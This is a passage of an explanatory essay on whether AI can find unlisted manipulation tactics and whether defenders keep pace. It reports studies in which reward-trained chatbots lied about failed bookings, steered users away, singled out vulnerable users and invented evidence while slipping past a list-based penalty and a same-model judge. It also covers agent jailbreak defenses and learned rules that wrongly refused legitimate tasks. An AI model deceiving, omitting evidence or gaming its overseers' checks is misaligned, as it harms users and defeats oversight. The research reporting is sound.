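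Corrections also worked. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy without the truth instruction, a second conversation rebutted its false claims, and people ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. But they got the correction immediately, from researchers who knew which conversations had misled them.

Even perfect checking of individual claims would miss some deception. With the truth instruction, only 5.9% of the claims supporting conspiracies were clearly false, yet belief still rose. Costello and colleagues think the model was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Margaret's chatbot could do the same by accurately describing the grant, the warranty and the low purchase price while leaving out that the pump costs more to run than its rivals. Every claim would pass a fact-check, so she would need to know what was missing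 to spot the deception.

Fact-checking is weaker still against private lies. No search engine could have told Margaret that the text about her gutters didn't come from Dan.

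## Can an AI find manipulation that is not on the list?

Psychologists and fraud investigators can list only the manipulation tactics that somebody has noticed, but an AI trained by reinforcement learning could pick up one that nobody knows about, including its developers. In this kind of training, a model tries many responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and high-scoring responses become more likely. If the reward measures how far a listener's opinion moved, anything that moves listeners' opinions will become more common, whether it is a good argument, a known trick or a tactic nobody has identified.

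### What a reward can find

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to sell heat pumps. The chatbot tries a different tactic in each of four conversations with similar customers: it lists the running costs, tells a story about a happy neighbour, invents a government grant, and writes all its prices out in words. The customers become 5, 2, 15 and 9 percentage points more likely to buy, respectively. A training method that compares each attempt with the average, about 8 points, will make the invented grant and the written-out prices more common. Nobody at the company has a name for the effect of writing prices in words, and they may never notice it. If the 9-point increase was a fluke, later conversations will correct the mistake.

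Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this problem is inherent in training a model to maximize a reward, because such training gives the model an incentive to influence whoever supplies the reward by any means available.

Training can only strengthen a tactic the model has tried. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade simulated people. They went through 1,800 situations twice and sampled four conversations per situation each time, for a total of 14,400. If the untrained model would use some tactic once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once in 14,400 is about 13%. A model could still reach a rare tactic gradually if a partial version of it already earned more reward than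 the alternatives.

Models also start from conventional tactics. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), models told to be persuasive rely even more on the information-based techniques they already used most. To find unfamiliar tactics, an AI therefore needs both unusual attempts and a reward for the ones that work.

### A booking assistant that stopped lying

In an early demonstration of the reward's effects, Williams and colleagues trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users, which were other language models playing customers. After each round, each chatbot learned to imitate its best-rated conversations and avoid its worst-rated ones.

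In one task, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event. The booking software always failed, but users couldn't see that, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to avoid mentioning the error by saying that the booking had gone through, casting doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carrying on as though it hadn't tried to book yet.

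As a defense, the researchers then had a second model read the conversations and remove any it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The chatbot changed tactics in response to a defense, without anyone planning it. However, steering had already appeared in training without a filter, so the chatbot didn't invent it to get past the filter. The filter removed the lies, which left steering as the option that earned more reward. The judge could see the failed bookings, and the researchers had told it that hiding an error from the user was an example of deception. It still let the steering through, so a longer list of forbidden behaviours might not have helped.

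Another of their experiments is better evidence that a chatbot can learn something in training that no list contains. Simulated users talked about problems such as gambling or smoking, and only some of them gave high ratings for encouragement to continue. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. In one version, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups. The chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible.

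The chatbot discovered a new way to choose victims, by picking people who like red. No warning about vulnerable customers would include that trait, and nobody had pointed it out to the chatbot. The researchers had planted the connection between liking red and being vulnerable, so the result isn't evidence about real people who like red. The chatbot then used ordinary encouragement on its victims, which most taxonomies would cover under flattery or something similar.

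### A prosecutor trained to win

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that measured tactics against a full taxonomy. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and another played a juror. The prosecutor received a fixed set of evidence and sent three messages, and the juror gave a probability of guilt after each one. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could check which claims the prosecutor had invented.

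The researchers started from the 40-technique taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues and split one entry, "exploiting weakness", into three narrower ones. They counted 11 of the resulting 42 strategies as misaligned. Four of these distort information, for example by inventing or misquoting evidence. The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an official, misstating the burden of proof and telling the juror what to believe. The 31 strategies counted as acceptable include some familiar forms of manipulation. Time pressure is acceptable, as in the original taxonomy. So are appeals to fear and guilt, and "priming", which influences people through small cues that they often don't notice.

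At first, the reward depended almost entirely on the juror:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score only encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. The researchers trained two small models this way, one with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with about 8 billion. Before training, the smaller model raised a sceptical juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 59% on average, and the larger one raised it to 47%. After training, both raised it to 96%.

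The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than a quarter, and invented claims rose more than fourfold, from about one per game to more than six. Lying was more common with a sceptical juror than with a neutral one. In one case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor produced a written confession and surveillance video from a pub, although the trial was before the First World War.

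The rules made lying unusually effective because the juror was told that the prosecutor might leave out some evidence, but that anything it revealed was true. A real juror would question the claim that a pub had surveillance cameras. The experiment therefore shows what a model may learn when its target can't check anything. Someone who believes everything an assistant tells her is in the same position.

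The prosecutor didn't always recognize its own inventions. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting invented claims from earlier games. Extra training made them nearly perfect at spotting inventions, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This is a problem for any defense that relies on a model to declare its own tactics, as the labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* did.

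### What the penalty changed

Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor the whole taxonomy and forbade the 11 misaligned strategies. This helped a little before training, but the effect faded as the model trained on the reward. In one game, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then gave the date of a letter and said the letter had been checked against estate records, although the evidence included neither detail.

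They had more success when they put the list into the reward. A judge model checked each game for the 11 strategies, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each one it found:

reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × misaligned strategies found

Ignoring the format score, suppose the juror starts at 10%. A prosecutor who gets the juror to 90% with three listed strategies gains 0.8 but loses 0.9 in penalties, for a score of −0.1. One who argues honestly and gets the juror to 50% scores 0.4. One who reaches 90% with a trick that isn't on the list scores 0.8. The penalty makes honest argument score higher than listed manipulation, but unlisted manipulation can still score highest. The penalty also counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness can invent five more without a further penalty.

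After training with the penalty, the number of listed misaligned strategies per game fell by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, while lying and misquoting were harder to remove. The models also gained less persuasiveness than they might have. Training with the penalty increased the movement in the juror's belief by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one. Training without the penalty, and with a simpler prompt, increased it by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger one.

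Results improved when the models first learned to imitate honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. Use of the listed strategies then fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and the juror's movement grew by 31.0% and 48.5%. Good examples seem to help a model find honest ways to win that it wouldn't have found alone.

### Auditing with the list used for the penalty

One can read these results as support for defenses based on lists of known tactics. The reward left the prosecutor free to use any tactic, and the tactics whose use grew most were inventing evidence, misquoting it and telling the juror what to conclude. Lawyers have known about all three for centuries. In a separate analysis of 8,800 games, these tactics were also among those most strongly associated with persuasion, so the models had little need for unfamiliar ones. This fits the argument that the weaknesses manipulators exploit stay much the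 same, although the juror here was an AI.

But the researchers looked for only 42 strategies, so a 43rd could have spread through the games without appearing in the results. They acknowledge in a footnote that the taxonomy isn't exhaustive. This gap matters more when the same list determines the penalty, because training then pushes the model towards tactics the audit leaves out. Suppose a prosecutor uses four manipulative tactics per game, three of which are on the list. If the penalty leads it to use one listed tactic and three unlisted ones, the audit will show a two-thirds drop in manipulation, even though the total hasn't changed.

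The experiment also used the same model as the juror, as the judge that applied the penalty, and as the auditor. If that model had a blind spot, a tactic that exploited it could persuade the juror, escape the penalty and go undetected in the audit.

The reduction in listed strategies is probably real. The pattern looked similar with a juror built on a different model, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's decisions in 30 games, including some from prosecutors trained with the penalty. However, the reviewers checked only decisions about the 11 listed strategies, so they weren't looking for new ones.

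The games contain one possible unlisted tactic, which is leaving out evidence. In the case of the stolen clothes, a Mrs Ackerman testified that she had carried the sailor's bag into the front room and put it on her bed. This could have helped the defendants, since it meant somebody else had moved the bag. In an example that Wei and colleagues present as a success, a prosecutor trained with the penalty didn't mention her in either of its two speeches. The juror's belief in guilt rose from 10% to 82%.

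Leaving out inconvenient evidence isn't one of the 11 misaligned strategies. The rules of the game allowed it, and the penalty didn't cause it, because the prosecutor trained without a penalty had also left Mrs Ackerman out of its first two speeches. But an assistant that left out inconvenient evidence when advising someone about a pension would be deceiving that person, and an audit based on this list would miss the deception.

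Omission can work even on someone who expects it. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained models using Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how a sender can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose 30 of the 100 heat pumps on sale would suit Margaret's house, and she will buy any pump that has at least a 50% chance of being suitable. If a chatbot recommends only the 30 suitable pumps, she will buy in 30 cases out of 100. If it also recommends 30 of the unsuitable ones, each recommended pump still has a 50% chance of suiting her house, so she will buy in 60.

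Margaret could know exactly how the chatbot chooses and still follow its advice. No single recommendation looks different from an honest one, so an auditor who read the conversations one at a time would find nothing wrong. The bias shows up only when someone compares many recommendations with the pumps that would have suited the customers.

Researchers could test whether a penalty drives a model towards unlisted tactics by penalizing a random half of the 11 strategies and auditing for all 11. If the unpenalized half became more common than in a model trained without any penalty, that would be direct evidence of displacement. The test would show how strongly the training pushes a model towards unlisted tactics, but it wouldn't find them. To look for them, readers who had never seen the list could go through the games and describe anything that struck them as unfair.

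### Tactics from Wikipedia

In the experiments so far, the reward selected among tactics the models happened to try. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, tried to generate more unusual tactics. When they asked language models for negotiating tactics, they got textbook ones such as starting with an extreme price, making small concessions and appealing to authority. They then gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles and asked it to turn each into about 12 tactics, which produced around 30,000.

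Some articles covered obvious subjects such as marketing and game theory, while others seemed unrelated to haggling. The article on negotiation, which mentions hostage negotiators, led to a tactic in which the buyer treated a consignment of coffee beans as hostages and asked the seller to name a ransom. An article about activation functions, a component of neural networks, led to one in which the buyer said his payment software was mathematically unable to go above $3.

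The researchers tested the tactics in a small market for coffee beans. An AI seller had ten beans, each worth $4 to it, and an AI buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Both sides gained at any price between $4 and $8 per bean, and a seller that accepted less than $4 would have done better not to sell.

When GPT-5 played both sides without any special tactics, neither side made a loss in 1,000 games. When the buyer used the tactics from Wikipedia, the seller made a loss in 0.2% of games if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% if it was GPT-5, and 17.1% if it was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Even 0.5% could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 tries, and could then reuse the tactic that worked.

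It is less clear that the tactics worked because they were unfamiliar. The buyers in the 1,000 loss-free games had no special tactics, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of an unusual tactic from the effect of having any aggressive plan. Huang and colleagues say that the sellers resisted textbook tactics, but they give no loss rate for those. A fairer comparison would test the sellers against thousands of ordinary tactics and thousands of strange ones.

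Many of the strange tactics are also new mostly in their wording, and a person who knew the standard taxonomies could classify them. One buyer claimed that a "Geneva Coffee Convention" limited the price to $2, which is a false appeal to authority. Another warned that a climate crisis would soon make the beans worthless, which is false urgency. A buyer who blames his payment software is pretending that he has no choice, as salespeople do when they say that their manager won't allow a discount. Surprisingly, AI sellers could apparently resist an ordinary appeal to authority and then give in to a silly one.

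Huang and colleagues think this happened because safety training draws on attacks that people can imagine and that work on people. A ploy that would fool hardly anyone rarely gets into the training material, so the models haven't practised responding to it. The researchers say a human would dismiss these ploys in a sentence. That is probably true of the hostage beans, but they didn't test any of the 30,000 tactics on people, and a few of the less absurd ones might work.

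They also promised to measure how well AI agents could resist such tactics. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* appears to be the follow-up. It tested four models on arranging meetings and buying goods for a user, sometimes against opponents trying to manipulate them. Some opponents used attacks designed by people, and others used tactics generated from Wikipedia. According to the benchmark's documentation, Microsoft's *Generating data*, the attacks were meant to extract private information, get a worse result for the user, or make the agent skip its checks.

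When arranging meetings, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with a manipulative opponent and ended up with substantially worse meeting times. When buying goods, they refused more often, but they already agreed to such poor prices with honest sellers that manipulation could hardly make the prices worse. Microsoft Research reports the results for familiar and unfamiliar tactics together, so the follow-up still doesn't show whether unfamiliar tactics are more effective.

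### Would any of this work on people?

There is fairly strong evidence that AI targets can fall for ploys their developers didn't anticipate, and that a program can produce thousands of these ploys. But a weakness in one version of a model may be gone from the next. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), an AI buyer facing a seller who begged for a higher price at first scored only 0.15 on a measure of how well it bargained. After training on the results of its negotiations, the same model scored 0.70.

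Experiments with simulated people show that training can find and exploit weaknesses in the simulation, but the source of those weaknesses matters. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated person one of four reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure, and took all four from published psychology. They also wrote rules for how the person would react. Under one of them, anyone who heard the same approach more than twice without being moved became permanently immune to it.

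Their trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model. But it trained on simulated people whose psychology the researchers had already written down. If real people have a weakness that isn't in the literature, a simulated person will share it only if the underlying language model learned it from human writing. A tactic that works in simulation may also exploit a quirk of the model that no human has. Liu and colleagues' persuader succeeded against other models it hadn't trained on, so its tactics are less likely to depend on a quirk of one model, but language models may share quirks.

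Liu and colleagues' persuader also had far better feedback than it could get from a person. After every message, the researchers asked the simulated listener three hidden questions, including whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any improvement in the answers. A chatbot talking to real people could learn only from their replies, ratings and purchases.

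To check their simulation, Cheng and You showed 149 conversations to 45 participants, who generally found that the AI listener had changed its mind in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. That makes the simulation plausible, but a person can find someone else's change of mind reasonable without being persuaded by the same message.

A 2024 user study by Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training a model to win human approval could make it better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. The participants were evaluating answers to factual and programming questions, so less was at stake than in a fraud or an election. The study suggests that rewarding approval can lead a model to mislead real people, but making a wrong answer convincing is hardly a new tactic.

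None of these experiments shows an AI discovering a human weakness that nobody had named. Most couldn't have, because they used AI targets, a fixed list of tactics, or both. A company that trains its chatbot on millions of real conversations would have a better chance, since its customers would supply both the unusual situations and the reward. But the company might not realize what the chatbot had found, because the first sign could be higher sales than its known tactics can explain, and a sales department would have little reason to investigate those.

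## Do defenders learn from every attack too?

An obvious reply to the argument that fixed defenses lose is that few large defenses are fixed. Email companies retrain their filters, banks change their rules after a week of heavy fraud, and people warn their friends about scam calls they nearly fell for. Attackers learn something from a failed attack, but defenders also learn what to look for, and a defender who protects millions of people sees far more attacks than any one criminal can make.

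Repetition can then work against the attacker. Suppose a scammer gradually sends one text to 100,000 people, and one recipient in 200 reports it. The chance that at least one of the first 1,000 recipients reports it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the phone company then blocks the text, the other 99,000 people don't have to recognise it as a scam. The scammer has to write and test a new text, while the phone company can keep blocking the old one with almost no effort. An attacker who gets past a defense like this keeps the advantage only until the defense changes.

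Email spam is a good test of this reply, because spammers and filters have been reacting to each other for more than twenty years.

### From hand-written rules to filters that learn

Programmers first tried to stop spam by writing rules. Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), describes spending about six months writing them. Simple rules worked well at first. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his honest emails. But the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules caused more false alarms.

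He then wrote a program that counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 honest ones. For each new email, it combined the evidence from the 15 most telling words, much like the filter in Dalvi and colleagues' game. It missed fewer than five spam emails in 1,000 and flagged no honest ones. It also picked up signs he had overlooked, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text. When spammers misspelled words to get past hand-written rules, the program counted the misspellings too, and they became stronger evidence of spam than the correct spellings, presumably because honest people hardly ever typed them.

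Graham wanted every user to have a "delete as spam" button, so that each person's filter would learn from their own mail. He got many emails about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked as a kind of password. A spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked might still not know which words would help with each recipient.

Graham tested his filter on his own mail, before spammers had much reason to adapt to filters like it. Spammers soon began adding innocent words to their emails. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well this worked. They trained two types of filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers had already tried it that the filters treated those words as a sign of spam. But adding words chosen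 to beat a particular filter cut the amount of spam it blocked by 63% to 99.9%.

Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on a set of 5,000 emails that included padded spam. The new filters blocked padded spam about as well as the old ones had blocked ordinary spam. An attacker needed more than 60,000 test emails on average to find the most effective words, and one round of retraining made those words useless.

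But the spammers in this test used the same word lists before and after retraining, so the test doesn't show how long the recovery would have lasted. The filters also flagged about one legitimate email in ten, though some of those were probably spam that users had mislabelled. Lowd and Meek considered making a filter's answers less consistent, but doubted it would help, since a spammer could send more test emails and average the results. They knew of no effective remedy except frequent retraining, and hoped companies could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

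### Fifteen billion emails a day

Email companies had the data to retrain their filters constantly because users reported spam every day. Google added a neural network to Gmail's filter in 2015. Less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam at the time (Van Allen, 2015, *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*). Firstpost (2019) reported that newer filters were catching another 100 million spam messages a day.

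Some of the best evidence for the counterargument comes from *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019). Of the phishing emails that Gmail was blocking, 68% were new variations, so a list of known emails would have missed them. But Bursztein explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Attacks Categorized as Extreme, Boutique and Bulk* that the new emails weren't necessarily very different, since attackers had often just tweaked old ones. The filter mostly had to handle new wording, the easiest of the three kinds of novelty. The 68% also leaves out the phishing emails that Gmail missed, which may have been more original.

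Google now uses language models as well. Wen (2024) says in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that one model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than Google could before. In the first month of that year's holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier. Google says in a 2026 statement, reprinted in TaxHeal's *How Google protecting you from scams and fraud*, that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day.

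If those figures are right, as many as 15 million unwanted emails still get through each day. Google can count a missed email only if somebody later recognises it, so the true number could be higher. The filter also learns nothing from scams that nobody notices.

### What kept the filters ahead, and what still gets through

Spammers have to send huge numbers of emails because so few people respond. Graham put the response rate at no more than 15 per million, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. An email that goes to millions of people soon reaches someone who reports it. Spam also has to sell something, which makes it look different from most people's ordinary mail. Graham expected filters to leave spammers with little more than a bland invitation to click on a link, which would attract fewer customers. He hoped they would eventually give up, but that part of his forecast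 was wrong.

These advantages shrink when an attack is small. Bursztein and Oliveira found that many phishing campaigns targeted only a few dozen people. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these campaigns lasted about seven minutes, compared with 13 hours for bulk campaigns. Few recipients will report an email within seven minutes, and a filter that learns from their reports the next day learns after the campaign has ended. AI worsens the problem by making every email different, and the university filters in Czybik and colleagues' study missed almost all of the AI-written emails.

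Speed matters for larger campaigns too. *Sunrise to Sunset* counted 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages in a year and found that the average campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. Defenders who needed a day to respond to such a campaign would have been too late to protect any of its victims, though they might have stopped the next one.

Attackers don't always lose an approach once it becomes known, either. Wen describes fake invoices as an old scam that was still extremely common in 2024. A filter can block one fake invoice and everything that closely resembles it, but a scammer can tell the same story in an email that looks different, or move somewhere with weaker filters. Americans lost $2.1 billion to scams on social media in 2025, up from $261 million in 2020, according to PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing*. Nobody knows how many of those scammers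 would otherwise have used email, but good email filters haven't stopped fraud from growing on social media.

### Can one victim's report protect everyone?

A scam often passes through several companies. The criminal may find his victim through an advertisement on one platform, call her on a mobile network, and have her transfer money from her bank. Each company may see only one part of the scam, so a report to her bank may do nothing to stop the advertisement.

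Companies have started to pool what they know about scams. The Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit clearing house, opened in January 2025. According to Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body that has joined the exchange, members share the web addresses, email addresses and other technical details of scams. Google Cloud's *Let's stop chasing ghosts* describes the aim as turning a report at one institution into an alert for the whole network. The exchange started with 40 million web addresses and domains and now holds more than 1.2 billion signals. Google has taken in more than 16 million signals and contributed more than 7 million. It also says signals from Britain's National Crime Agency recently helped it find and disrupt a fraud network in West Africa.

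Phone companies can contribute information that banks don't have. The makers of Scam Signal say in Business Wire that British banks have used it since 2024 to spot scams in progress from live call data. Mobile operators also pass intelligence about scams to banks and online platforms, according to GSMA's *Scams Policy Overview* (2026). In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord to share more of this intelligence (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*).

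Most of the published results count signals, which is a poor measure of how much money the schemes have saved. A billion web addresses could include many that criminals abandoned long ago. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a study by Nick Maxwell of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, examined 37 data-sharing platforms. It found that 91% of anti-fraud leaders called sharing across borders essential, but most of the platforms still focused on one country. Companies also worry about who would be liable if a shared signal led one of them to take down a legitimate website.

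Shared signals, unlike lists of tactics, can help stop a scam whose wording matches no known tactic. The text from the fake Dan contained no link and none of the usual red flags, but it contained an account number. If the thief had already used that account to rob a roofer's customer in Leeds, her report could have led Margaret's bank to stop the payment, even if neither bank knew what he had written. He can avoid this by opening a new account for each victim, which takes more effort than rewriting a text.

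### What the passengers on United 93 learned

People can learn from an attack within an hour if the news reaches them. On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four American airliners and made announcements on three of them to deceive the passengers. The deception relied on passengers expecting an ordinary hijacking, in which they could hope to survive by sitting still. According to the 9/11 Commission, official procedures at the US agencies responsible for air traffic and air defense also presumed that a hijacking would take "the traditional form".

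United 93 took off at 8:42, more than 25 minutes late. By the time the hijackers attacked its crew at 9:28, two other planes had hit the World Trade Center. A few minutes later a hijacker told the passengers that there was a bomb on board and that they should stay seated. Passengers and crew began to phone people on the ground. The National Park Service's *Frequently asked questions* counts 37 calls by 13 people, and in at least five of them the callers and their families talked about the attacks in New York. One caller said the passengers were voting on whether to rush the hijackers. The passengers began their assault at 9:57, 29 minutes after the hijacking started. The hijackers crashed the plane into a field in Pennsylvania, killing everyone on board. The plane was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington, where the 9/11 Commission believes the hijackers meant to hit the Capitol or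 the White House.

Nobody had trained the passengers to recognise a suicide hijacking. They learned what had happened from people the hijackers didn't control, and that was enough to defeat the deception.

Official warnings moved more slowly. At 9:07, air traffic controllers in Boston asked the national command center to tell pilots to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the center acted on the request. At 9:19, a United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began warning his flights on his own initiative. His message reached United 93 at 9:24, and the captain asked him to confirm it at 9:26, two minutes before the attack.

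The passengers' response also depended on time and luck. United 93 took off late, so there was news for its passengers to hear. On American 77, another hijacked plane, a passenger's husband told her by phone about two earlier crashes, but she gave no sign of expecting a third, and the plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37. The hijackers on United 93 knew about the phone calls and didn't seem to care. The Commission suggests that the hijacker flying the plane may not have realised that callers would hear about the attacks in New York.

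The attack was also impossible to miss once it had happened, unlike a slight bias in a chatbot's advice.

### AI agents that write rules after each attack

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading email or editing software. Attackers try to trick agents into harmful actions. Because the agents' developers can record every attempt in full, they have tried to build defenses that learn from attacks automatically.

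*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches that earlier systems took. Some developers retrained the agent's model against new attacks, which was expensive, and they had to repeat it whenever they switched models. Others gave the agent a memory of past safety cases to consult, but didn't turn its own failures into new rules.

Le and colleagues' system does write new rules. After each task, an AI judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did anything harmful. If so, the system writes a short rule about what to check and how to respond next time, and groups related rules under a more general one. Before each new task, it selects up to three relevant rules and adds them, along with the general rules above them, to the agent's instructions. The agent's model stays the same.

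To test the system, Le and colleagues used two attack programs that kept changing their approach in response to the agent's answers. They compared it with four defenses that don't learn during use. These are the percentages of harmful requests on which the attacks succeeded:

| Agent's model and attack program | No defense | Best fixed defense | Self-evolving defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
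| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Learning made a large difference for the agent that was easiest to attack. With the other two models, the learning defense sometimes beat a fixed one by less than two percentage points, so a good fixed defense on a stronger model can do nearly as well.

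The general rules seem to matter. With DeepSeek, a defense that only stored successful attacks cut X-Teaming's success rate from 50% to 19.7%. Turning the stored attacks into rules cut it to 14%, and grouping those rules under general ones cut it to 7.8%. A general rule can catch a variation that none of the specific rules describe.

Le and colleagues also tried switching off the learning after the first 100 harmful requests. In this test with GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% with the rules frozen at that point, and 9.4% when the system kept learning. The frozen rules provided about 70% of the benefit, probably because later attacks from the same program resembled the earlier ones. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their system may do worse against attacks that are very different from those it has seen.

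### When a defense learns the wrong lesson

A system that learns from its mistakes can also learn bad rules from false alarms. Le and colleagues gave an agent a frozen set of learned rules, and its score on one set of legitimate tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. It also began refusing 5.1% of the tasks. When it kept learning, its score fell to 63.1%. Some tasks included a step that looked harmful on its own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked these tasks as harmful, and the system then wrote rules that blocked similar legitimate tasks.

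Attackers can cause such errors deliberately. In 2008 Nelson reported that attackers who controlled 1% of the emails a spam filter learned from could make the filter unusable. One of the two defenses in the study greatly reduced the damage. A company that learns from user reports therefore has to decide which reports to trust, and checking them can slow it down.

The judge may also miss an attack. In Le and colleagues' tests, it used the same underlying model as the agent, so both could miss the same attacks, like the juror and the judge in the Old Bailey experiment. The system would record an attack that fooled both as an ordinary finished task and learn nothing from it.

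### Attacks that defenders write themselves

Defenders can start learning before an attack has its first victim. Lowd and Meek made the padded spam they used for retraining, and the one image defense that withstood Athalye and colleagues' attacks had been trained on attacks its makers generated. Le and colleagues' system can also start with rules drawn from earlier attacks, so it doesn't have to learn them from attacks on its first users.

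Language models can now produce such attacks in bulk. Huang and colleagues generated thousands of odd negotiating tactics from Wikipedia to find weaknesses in AI agents before criminals did. They tested the tactics but didn't report training agents to resist them, so it isn't clear how much training on even 30,000 tactics would help against ones the generator didn't produce.

Defenders who generate attacks themselves also get examples that no user would report, because they know where they put the manipulation, as the experimenters in the online bookshop did. A company could have an AI try thousands of ways to steer volunteers' choices, record which ones worked without the volunteers noticing, and train a detector on those conversations.

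The company would also create a catalogue of effective, hard-to-notice tactics that would be very useful to a manipulator if it leaked. If the most effective conversations turned out to be the ones with the most facts, the detector would wrongly flag honest advisers, just as a rule against dense argument would.

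## How fast must a defender learn?

An attacker learns from messages that fail, and a defender learns from messages that get through. Which of them gains more depends on how soon and how reliably each finds out what happened. Computer scientists have calculated that a defender who always finds out needs to make surprisingly few mistakes while learning. The number of mistakes grows when he doesn't find out, or when attackers respond to what he has learned.

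### At most ten mistakes

Suppose a bank is choosing among 1,024 rules for telling scam messages from honest ones. One rule is always right, but the bank doesn't know which. It can use the halving algorithm, which Littlestone analysed in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). The bank classifies each message the way most of the remaining rules do. Once it learns whether the message was a scam, it discards every rule that was wrong.

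Whenever the bank makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules voted for it, so the bank discards at least half. It can halve 1,024 only ten times before a single rule is left, and it never discards the right one. It therefore makes at most ten mistakes, however many messages arrive:

mistakes ≤ log₂ (number of candidate rules)

This holds even if an attacker chooses every message and the order in which they arrive. Doubling the number of rules raises the maximum number of mistakes by only one, so the bank can consider a great many rules. For example, if the right rule could be any combination drawn from 20 warning signs, there are over a million possible rules, but the bank will make at most 20 mistakes.

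Littlestone points out that nobody can say how early the mistakes will come. An attacker could send the same familiar scam for years before trying one the bank hasn't learned to recognise. The limit also counts all mistakes equally, though any one of the ten could empty somebody's savings account.

The proof assumes that the right rule is among the candidates. No rule about wording can be right if the real Dan and the thief send Margaret the same text. A novel tactic can also defeat a rule that has worked perfectly until then. A related method copes with imperfect rules by giving a rule less weight after each error instead of discarding it. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give its limit:

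mistakes ≤ 2.4 × (mistakes by the best rule + log₂ (number of candidate rules))

If the best of the 1,024 rules is wrong 20 times, the bank makes at most 72 mistakes. But if new tactics keep appearing and even the best rule gets one message in 100 wrong, the limit is 2,424 mistakes over 100,000 messages, and it keeps rising as more messages arrive.

### What if nobody tells the bank it was wrong?

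The proof also assumes that the bank learns the truth after every decision. Spam filters often get no such feedback, because few people check the emails a filter has blocked. Researchers call this problem "apple tasting", since someone who throws an apple away never learns whether it was good.

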